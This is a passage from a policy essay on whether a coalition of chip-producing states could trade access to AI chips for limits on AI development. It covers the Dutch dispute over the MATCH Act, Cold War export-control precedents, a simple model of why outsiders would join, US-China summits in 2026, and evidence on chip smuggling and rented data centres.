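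The Dutch government has fought the MATCH Act all year. In June its ministers visited Washington for the second time in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the government formally rejected the act in November, citing sovereignty and economic risk. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that a week later the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Sjoerdsma then cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington again, according to Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026).

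The Dutch accept export controls in principle and already withhold ASML's best machines from China. They object that the proposed restrictions go too far and that another country's legislature would be imposing them. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, similarly said that allies should agree on export restrictions by consultation.

### What CoCom's history suggests

CoCom faced many of the same disputes during the Cold War. It began work in 1950 without a treaty and eventually had 17 members, including most of NATO plus Japan and Australia. Members agreed on lists of goods to withhold from communist countries, and each enforced the lists through its own law. A member needed the consent of all the others to make an exception for a major sale.

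CoCom lasted until 1994 even though it had no power to punish anyone. Its members feared the same enemy, and most depended on American military protection and, in the early years, American aid. The Battle Act, a US law of 1951, threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, though presidents routinely waived the penalty.

Even so, its members disagreed about how much trade to give up. During the Korean War they adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain wanted access to the Chinese market and dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, and other members soon followed. In the 1970s, the United States began seeking more exceptions than any other member. *Economic Containment* (1992), Michael Mastanduno's history of the committee, argues that this damaged American leadership, because Washington could hardly ask others to refuse sales that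 it was making. Allies could object to the H200 decision for the same reason.

The closest parallel to the MATCH Act is a dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982. President Reagan barred European companies that used American technology from supplying equipment for it. Britain, France and other allies told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban within months. ASML may be less able to defy the United States, because it relies on many American parts and develops its EUV light source in San Diego. But the pipeline case suggests that coercing allies can shift the argument from the adversary to the allies' sovereignty, even when they all fear that adversary.

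CoCom's most notorious breach also involved machine tools. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that could shape quieter submarine propellers. They got export licences by misdescribing the equipment. Allied governments found out from a whistleblower after the machines had arrived, and the scandal became public in 1987. Congress then barred Toshiba Machine from the American market for three years, and Japan toughened its penalties.

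The sale was worth only about $17 million, but the machines could make propellers for years. A coalition faces a similar danger with chipmaking equipment, since a few machines delivered illicitly could make chips for years.

CoCom offers little precedent for the other half of the coalition's plan, in which members also limit themselves. Its members withheld technology from their rivals but accepted no matching limits on their own weapons. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is even weaker because members coordinate their control lists but cannot veto one another's sales, and because Russia is a member.

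### Lost sales, compensation and votes

An agreement to withhold chips costs some members much more than others. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year. Based on its third-quarter revenue of €11.7 billion, that would be about €2.3 billion a quarter. ASML made a profit of €5 billion in that quarter, so losing China would hurt but probably wouldn't endanger the company.

A coalition has to withstand lobbying in Washington as well as in The Hague, because American firms also resist losing sales. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips. In 2025 it lobbied, with White House support, to keep an earlier export bill out of the defence package, and Banks told its chief executive in December that the campaign had cost $5 million.

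A company also worries that rivals will take the customers it gives up. If Japan did not match Dutch restrictions on immersion DUV machines, for example, Nikon could win ASML's Chinese orders. When coalition members impose the same rules simultaneously, companies no longer have this worry about rivals inside the coalition, though they still lose the sales.

Members could compensate the losers directly, for instance by guaranteeing future orders for lithography machines, or by placing a small levy on AI chip sales within the coalition and paying the proceeds to companies that had lost licensed business elsewhere. Compensation would cost less while demand for lithography machines exceeds supply. No such scheme exists, and Washington asks ASML to give up Chinese sales while reserving a share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue for itself.

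Members would also want a say in the rules, since money wouldn't settle the Dutch complaint about being dictated to. They could borrow a rule from CoCom, which kept its embargo in place when members disagreed about an exception. Under such a rule, the United States would have needed Dutch and Japanese consent to license the H200, and an outsider could have been more confident that exclusion would last. The MATCH Act would instead have allies copy American controls within 150 days while leaving Washington free to relax its own.

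Giving every member a veto also has a drawback. If adding a control required unanimity, one government could block it indefinitely to protect its national champion. A coalition might therefore let a large majority add controls but require every chip-producing member to agree before anyone relaxed them. The same voting rules could apply to deciding whether an outsider had met the safety conditions for access. The United States would lose some freedom under such a system, and its recent conduct gives little sign that it would accept this. In return, its allies would have more reason to enforce the controls because they had chosen them.

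### What Pax Silica and the Paris Call commit members to

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a current alliance of chip-producing states. In a non-binding declaration, its members say they will cooperate on supply chains for minerals, energy, chips and AI models, invest together, and protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern". The declaration doesn't limit members' AI development, require them to test models, or promise chips to countries that adopt safety rules.

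Members can still disagree about export controls, and may not even have easy access to chips. Singapore was among the first to sign, but it is one of the five countries for which BIS has just introduced licence requirements. DutchNews reported in June that the Netherlands was joining a US chip pact while fighting the export curbs on ASML.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate". These are modest steps towards the safety rules that O'Keefe and Amodei propose. But the text sets no deadlines or common limit on risk, and each signatory can decide when testing is appropriate. It also offers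 no chips as a reward for compliance, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

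## Whether access and exclusion would bring outsiders in

No government has yet offered AI chips in return for limits on AI, so there is no record of how states respond to such an offer. But the choice an outsider would face is simple enough to describe, and governments have made comparable offers over ozone and nuclear technology.

### The condition for joining

Let *A* be the value to an outsider of full access to the coalition's chips, and let *c* be the cost of accepting the coalition's limits. An outsider that joins gets *A* − *c*. One that refuses still gets a share *L* of that access through leakage, plus the value *d* of the chips it makes itself. It gains by joining if

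*A* − *c* ≥ *LA* + *d*, which rearranges to (1 − *L*)*A* ≥ *c* + *d*.

The left side is the access that exclusion actually takes away. Suppose *A* is 100 and *c* is 30. These values, and those of *L* and *d* below, are illustrative because nobody has measured any of them for a real country.

| Leakage *L* | Own chips *d* | Access lost by refusing, (1 − *L*)*A* | *c* + *d* | Does it join? | Highest *c* it would accept |
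|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 80 | 50 | Yes | 60 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 80 | 70 | Yes | 40 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 60 | 50 | Yes | 40 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 60 | 70 | No | 20 |

With these numbers, the outsider refuses only if leakage and its own production both rise. Even then, it would accept limits under which it loses no more than 20. A coalition with weak leverage can therefore get outsiders to accept mild limits, such as safety tests, but it needs much more leverage to get them to halt their largest training runs.

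The inequality assumes that the outsider would stop needing its own chips once it joined. If it kept using them, part of their value would appear on both sides and cancel out, so joining would look more attractive. But the outsider would also find it easier to leave later.

### Fear, distrust and status

In the inequality, limits count only against joining. But a government that is afraid of AI may want some of them anyway, which lowers *c*. It may also want the coalition to stay restrained, which gives it another reason to join if members would resume racing without it. In the last row of the table, the outsider falls 10 short, so it would join if it valued the coalition's continued restraint at 10 or more. A coalition that promised unconditional restraint would lose this inducement, though it might gain some trust.

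Distrust has the opposite effect. The inequality assumes that the coalition will certainly keep its promises and carry out its threats, and Washington's record on chip exports gives an outsider reason to doubt both. In the first row of the table, the outsider gets 70 by joining, 40 if it is cut off, and 100 if it refuses but keeps its access. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it stays cut off if it refuses and a 90% chance that it keeps its access if it joins. If it loses access after joining, it drops the limits and falls back to 40. Joining is then worth 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 67 on average, while refusing is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46. If both chances are only 60%, joining is worth 58 and refusing 64, so the outsider refuses even though the chips and the limits haven't changed.

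An outsider may also distrust the chips themselves. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, after American legislators had proposed tracking exported chips. Location checks and remote shut-off make chips safer for the coalition to sell but less attractive to buyers.

Status matters as well, since a government that yields in public to a foreign threat can lose support at home. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay by the student Charlie Andrade, applies this sort of reasoning to the past decade of American tariffs and export controls. It borrows three conditions for successful economic pressure from the political scientist William Norris. The target must need the trade more than the state applying pressure does, have nowhere else to buy, and face a demand small enough to concede. Andrade thinks American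 pressure on China met none of them. In his view, Beijing saw a choice between self-sufficiency and indefinite American dominance, and would not have accepted American dominance on any terms.

A lack of other sellers means low *L* and *d*, and a modest demand means low *c*. But the inequality leaves out the coalition's own losses from excluding a country, so it cannot show whether the coalition would carry out its threat against one able to retaliate.

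### What earlier clubs achieved

Economists call an arrangement like this a club, because members share a benefit that they can deny to non-members. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus modelled one for carbon emissions. Members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that didn't. Without a penalty, cooperation in the model collapsed, because each country preferred to let others cut emissions. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, tariffs of a few per cent were enough to bring in most of the world. At much higher carbon prices, such tariffs no longer worked. Similarly, a chip coalition needs more leverage over outsiders when its AI limits require them to give up more.

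Nordhaus assumed that excluded countries would not retaliate, and wanted trade law changed to forbid retaliation. This assumption favours the club most when the outsider is large, because a country like China can respond to a tariff with its own, while a small exporter can do little.

No full climate club exists, but the European Union has started charging importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement. Turkey, which sells a lot of both to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market. China and India attacked the charge as protectionism.

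The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent. It committed its members to phasing down the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and barred them from trading those chemicals with non-members. It also required them to stop importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, from non-members. South Korea, whose manufacturers depended on exports, joined in 1992, largely to avoid these restrictions.

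China and India could make the chemicals themselves and had huge home markets for refrigerators, so *d* in the inequality was high. Both held out for money, and in 1990 the members created a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes, promising to increase it from $160 million to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

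The Montreal Protocol had two advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Chemical companies were developing affordable substitutes for CFCs, so complying with the limits became cheaper over time, whereas a country that gives up a frontier model has no harmless substitute. The United States had also concluded that cutting CFCs was worth the cost to itself even if other countries did nothing. It had banned most aerosol sprays containing them in 1978, nine years before the protocol, so it was asking others to adopt limits it had already begun to impose on itself.

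The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the closest precedent for exchanging technology for restraint. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return gained access to civilian nuclear technology under inspection. South Korea ratified it in 1975, after the United States and Canada made ratification a condition of their help with power reactors. South Korea also relied on American troops for its defence, so reactors were only part of the pressure. North Korea, a much poorer country, left the treaty in 2003 and accepted severe isolation because its rulers thought they needed the bomb to survive.

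Large states got better terms. The treaty recognised China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964, as one of five countries entitled to nuclear weapons. China still did not join until 1992, and it gave up none of its weapons. India never joined. In 1974 it tested a device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then tightened their rules, but in 2008 they exempted India because the United States wanted a closer partnership with it. India therefore got civilian nuclear technology without signing the treaty. An outsider with its own chip industry might reasonably hope to get access without joining, too.

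### States without chip industries

Most countries make no advanced chips and have no company close to the frontier of AI. For them *d* is nearly zero and *c* is small, because a country gives up little by promising to test frontier models if nobody there is building one. Many would probably accept the coalition's terms just to get the chips.

One chip-poor state, the United Arab Emirates, has already changed an important relationship to secure its supply of chips. Under American pressure, its leading AI company, G42, removed Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese firms in 2023 and 2024. G42 hoped to get American chips in return, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. Washington had asked for distance from China and better security, which is a different commitment from limiting AI.

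Recruiting such countries would do little to limit frontier AI directly, since they aren't developing it. They matter mainly because chips and rented computing power can reach China through them. If new members enforced the rules and cut leakage from 0.4 to 0.2, the outsider in the last row of the table would move to the second row, where it joins. The offer therefore has to be most generous to the countries that would lose most by enforcing the rules. A country that earns money from data centres serving Chinese customers has a much higher *c* than one that only wants a few chips for its hospitals.

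These countries could also turn to China. O'Keefe warns that a coalition may have to compete with Chinese technological aid that comes with fewer conditions. China may have few chips to spare, but many governments want AI services more than chips, and Chinese companies give away the weights of capable models. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's national model now builds on Alibaba's Qwen, as does the Emirates' K2-Think. The Emirates chose Qwen despite accepting American terms for hardware.

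American policy has made Chinese models more attractive. On 12 June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders, because any business could download it and run it on its own machines. They also report that after the order Sakana, a leading Japanese AI company, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

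Washington later reversed the ban. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that after the ban it will be hard to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models entirely, since they might lose access to American ones overnight. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly advises middle powers to avoid relying on AI infrastructure they don't control.

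Countries that choose a Chinese model still need chips to run it, so the coalition keeps some influence over them. But for many purposes, a downloaded model needs only a modest number of chips. The coalition would have a stronger offer if it promised models and reliable service along with the hardware, under terms that no single government could suspend.

### What Beijing did when it could buy better chips

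Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China was an accidental test of how much Beijing wants American chips. China didn't have to accept any limits on AI, so *c* was zero. Chinese AI companies wanted the chips, which were better than anything they could buy at home. But according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Beijing discouraged them from buying, to push demand towards Chinese chipmakers.

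Beijing partly relented in July 2026. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could buy limited numbers of H200s if they told officials how many they needed and why. The total might stay below 200,000, less than half of what the companies had asked for, according to Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026). In Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), analysts said that Beijing meant to ease a training bottleneck temporarily and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

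The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) says that American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) reports that these were to go to Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them. In November, *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (CNews, 2026) reported that hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting idle there because Beijing would not let them into the mainland.

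Two weeks later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is consistent with the reports from Hong Kong, since a company has little reason to order more chips before its last batch is approved.

Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that China cannot be putting the fastest route to human-level AI above everything else, since a country doing that would not refuse the better chip. Beijing might equally be competing over a longer period, accepting weaker models now to escape American control later. Either way, Beijing valued a guaranteed market for its own chipmakers more than a supply that Washington could cut off again.

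This is a bad sign for the coalition's offer, but Beijing might still accept a better one. The H200 was already a generation old, and Beijing eased its restrictions when the shortage began to hurt. No one has yet offered China the newest chips with a credible promise of continued supply. Making that offer would be risky for the coalition, because China could use the years of supply to build up computing power and then leave.

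### Rare earths as counter-pressure

China can also try to make exclusion too damaging for the coalition to maintain. In April 2025 it restricted exports of some rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. According to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026), this was retaliation for Trump's tariffs. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), an unsigned newsletter, says exporters need a licence for each sale of any of seven elements, including two critical for magnets in electric vehicles and missiles.

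In October 2025 Beijing announced much broader export controls. They covered five more rare earth elements and some processing technology, and for the first time applied to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long claimed the same kind of power over foreign chips made with American tools.

Beijing paused the October controls a month later, in the truce that also suspended the American rule on subsidiaries of listed companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) went further, saying that China would "effectively eliminate" both its current and its proposed rare-earth controls, but the April licences remain in force. After the next summit, in May 2026, the White House said that China would address American shortages of several minerals, but S&P Global (2026) noted that Beijing didn't mention the promise in its own statements.

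Beijing has kept the pauses short. On 9 November it extended the suspension of the October controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, the same day the American suspension expires, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate pause on curbs affecting gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and other manufacturers use, lasts until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

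China has already found a way to loosen chip controls without accepting limits on AI. It supplied minerals in return for relief from an export rule, and it can withhold the minerals again. As long as that exchange is available, Beijing has less reason to accept AI restraint to get access to chips.

### Official warnings and the 2026 summits

Chinese leaders also express concern about AI itself. At the White House in September 2026, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Andrade writes in an essay for China Focus that the US and Chinese governments have both signalled concern about losing control of general-purpose AI, and that Beijing published as many national standards on AI safety in the first half of 2025 as it had from 2022 to 2024.

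China also has some of the regulatory processes that limits would require. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that public AI services there must pass a security assessment before release, and that more than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025. MacCarthy says the system exists to control content, but thinks officials could easily adapt it to safety. He adds that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users. Beijing might therefore find it easy to require safety tests before release. A ceiling on training would require more change, since nothing in the existing system resembles one.

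Foreign inspectors could also make even mild limits harder for governments to accept. A government that willingly tests its own models may strongly object to outsiders watching the tests.

Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by the end of November. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) lists the main results of the first two meetings, in Beijing in May and Washington in September. These results included a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of trade, an extended truce and better communication about AI risks.

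At a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Xi wanted more safeguards at the summit and Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

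Before the third meeting, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the talks would also cover methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Afterwards he announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi calling for joint work on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. The same day, Trump told the wider gathering of Pacific leaders that he opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

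None of the announced results limits how either country trains AI, and none ties chip sales to AI safety. Xi risked little while Trump was refusing the kind of rules that would test whether Xi meant what he said. Still, China was the side asking for more cooperation on AI safety at these meetings, which is some evidence that Beijing would not reject every limit. A fourth meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

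### Whether controls prevent or produce an agreement

Sebastian Mallaby, a writer on economics, supported the 2022 chip controls but now has doubts. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he argues that Washington had to choose between treating China as the threat and recruiting it to help keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. By withholding chips, Washington chose the first and could hardly expect China's help with the second. Mallaby would have the two countries agree to ban the release of dangerous model weights, then supply AI to all other countries on condition that they accept the same ban. Few could refuse, because almost all of them depend on American chips.

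His guest, Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, replied that officials had considered managing AI jointly with China and rejected the idea. They thought a large American lead would be safer, and doubted that Beijing would cooperate in good faith. He said Chinese officials see arms control as a tool the United States used to win the Cold War against the Soviet Union. Mallaby had just returned from China and found more interest in controlling AI there than McGuire's account suggests, though he had mostly met academics and company leaders rather than the officials who would have to sign an agreement.

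McGuire also argued that rivals can cooperate on safety without sharing technology freely. During the Cold War, Americans quietly worked with the Soviets on locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Though otherwise hostile, both sides wanted to stop thieves and rogue officers.

Chatham House, a British think tank, objects to relying on controls for different reasons. It argues that China can work around them through smuggling and more efficient algorithms, and that Washington changes policy too often for allies to plan. In terms of the inequality, Mallaby argues that trying to exclude China makes joining politically harder, while Chatham House argues that exclusion takes away less than its supporters think. A coalition could address Chatham House's objection by enforcing its controls better, but that might worsen the problem Mallaby describes.

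O'Keefe, by contrast, treats the power to exclude as the foundation of the bargain. Anthropic, in its paper on 2028, likewise expects safety talks to go best when America is far ahead. A state that can buy every chip it wants doesn't need to accept conditions, so the controls at least create something to negotiate over.

The record since 2022 fits neither side's argument very well. Chip controls have not ruled out cooperation on AI safety, since Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Trump and Xi reached their understanding in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department announced new chip restrictions. But these agreements are modest, and McGuire's example of nuclear locks suggests that governments can reach such agreements without leverage, because both sides want them.

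The controls have given China a reason to negotiate, but so far it has negotiated over minerals and tariffs, partly because American officials have never said which limits on AI would earn it more chips. The coalition could fairly easily test whether China would accept such a trade by offering a fixed number of chips for a specific step, such as letting foreign inspectors watch a pre-release test. If China refused, the coalition would learn a lot about *c*.

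Fear of superintelligence might bring outsiders in even if trade in chips does not. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), from the institute behind the draft treaty to ban large training runs, compares an AI agreement to wartime alliances between enemies. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and Churchill allied with the Soviet Union when Germany invaded it. In this view, the United States and China would join forces once they saw superintelligence as the greater threat, regardless of what chips were offered.

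MIRI lists only alliances that formed. Britain and France tried to ally with the Soviet Union in the summer of 1939, when the danger from Germany was already obvious. The talks failed, largely because neither side trusted the other, and Stalin signed a pact with Hitler instead. He became Britain's ally only after Germany attacked the Soviet Union. Governments that waited for a comparable attack by an AI might have no chance to respond.

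## Leakage through smuggling and rented data centres

The coalition's offer of chips gives an outsider little reason to accept limits if it can get enough computing power without them. China has obtained restricted computing power by smuggling chips and by renting them in other countries' data centres. Huawei has also ended up with processors that TSMC made for a different customer. Smuggling breaks US export law, but renting was mostly legal until November 2026.

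### How many chips smugglers have moved

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun soon after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told a House committee in 2025 that there was no public evidence of it before then. Industry sources told him that large H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024.

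Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate the number from court filings, press investigations and trade records. The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, and a newer B200 counts as slightly more than two.

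Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the trade. At the supply end, it added up the diversions that prosecutors or journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

The second adjustment, for undetected smuggling, matters most. If 130,000 H100-equivalents remain after the reductions, Epoch AI's central assumption that a quarter of all smuggling is detected gives a true total of 520,000. The total would be about 160,000 if 80% were detected, and 1.3 million if only 10% were. There is no measured detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI based its assumption partly on the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

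Epoch AI estimated smuggling from the Chinese side by multiplying the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each might handle. Reporters had found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, but their sales ranged from dozens of chips a month to thousands in a single order. This method gives a central estimate of 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the supply side.

The rough agreement between the two methods is only mildly reassuring, because both rely on some of the same press investigations and may count some of the same chips. Epoch AI also combined them by averaging their simulated results, which produces too narrow a range if the methods share errors. Two unproven cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power on the list of alleged diversions.

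Earlier estimates are lower but compatible. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a rough check, it found 132 Chinese online listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. The newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

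Trade statistics provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, and not every server contains restricted chips, but a gap of over $3 billion is large enough to take seriously as a possible sign of smuggling.

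The highest figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), the firm's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. An H100 uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. If many of the chips were newer models, the total would be higher. A million is in the upper half of Epoch AI's range, though the SemiAnalysis figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

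### What prosecutors have alleged and what they have proved

| Case | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees (US) | $2.5 billion of servers allegedly diverted | Indictment; prosecutors specify $510 million that reached China |
| Megaspeed (Singapore) | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Criminal investigation; on the Entity List since November 2026 |
| Three men in Singapore | $390 million of servers | Charged with fraud in February 2025 |
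| Hao Global (US) | 1,776 H100s | Guilty plea |

The largest smuggling case is one that US prosecutors brought against employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of selling $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers to a front company that was sending servers on to China. They argue that the company could not have stored or used so many machines, and that most went to China through brokers. But they specify only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumes that China received between half and all of the $2.5 billion. No court has yet ruled on the accusations.

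The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is less direct. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 when it inspected Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 could be in China or somewhere else Nvidia didn't look. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

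The US government opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). On 23 November, the Commerce Department added six Megaspeed companies and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba to the Entity List. In its notice, the department cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any diversion had taken place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Megaspeed says it obeys all export laws.

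Politics partly explains the 17 months between the site inspection and the listing. Treasury Secretary Bessent said four agencies had wanted to list Megaspeed but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Enforcement can therefore stall when officials disagree about how hard to press China, even if investigators have a suspect, a seller and a large discrepancy in the inventory.

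The case against Hao Global, a Texas company, is the best established of these because it ended in a guilty plea. But the 1,776 chips that apparently reached China account for less than 1% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. Public records also show small purchases. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 diverted shipments worth a total of $13.4 million. Both findings show that the trade exists, but they are weak evidence of its size.

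### The processors TSMC made for Huawei

Smuggling estimates leave out what may be the largest single leak, silicon made by TSMC that ended up in Huawei's AI chips. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, the Chinese chip designer that had ordered the dies. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The Commerce Department added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

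Allen wrote in March 2025 that government officials had told CSIS that TSMC made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip uses two dies, so the stock would make about a million chips. Each chip performs around 800 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, about 80% of an H100's speed. The dies could provide up to 800,000 H100-equivalents, though Huawei will lose some of them in packaging. The high-bandwidth memory that Samsung shipped to China in December 2024 would supply most of those chips, so a memory shortage need not have limited Huawei's production.

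On these figures, one customer's orders may have given China more computing power than all the smuggling in Epoch AI's central estimate. The figure of two million comes from unnamed officials and has not been tested in court. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. Foundries must now presume that any advanced processor is a restricted chip, which should make a repeat harder but does not affect the dies Huawei already holds.

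### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies can also train models on restricted chips without importing them. In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and bring the results home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report (Fortune, 2025). By November 2026, the Journal was describing huge Malaysian data centres as a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*).

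None of this necessarily broke the law. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley, BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules. The bureau repeated this view in 2014. An export meant sending someone a machine, software or controlled technology, whereas customers who rent a distant chip receive only the output of the programs they run.

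The AI Diffusion Rule's import caps would have limited the problem indirectly, but the Trump administration dropped them and took 18 months to replace the rule. In the meantime, according to AsiaOne, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Parekh argues that Washington chose this system, and for good reasons, since American companies kept their sales and the chips stayed outside China.

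Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were commercially available to rent. That is an upper limit on what China could have rented, but it is far too high to be very useful because the rest of the world rents the same chips.

Renting chips to China is much safer for the coalition than selling them. A data centre's operator can cut off a customer immediately, while a chip in Shenzhen keeps working for years. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made this case in an article for CNAS, "America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China". Rented access would also suit the coalition's offer, because members could supply it in return for limits on AI and withdraw it if the customer broke them, although the customer would keep any model it had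 already trained.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

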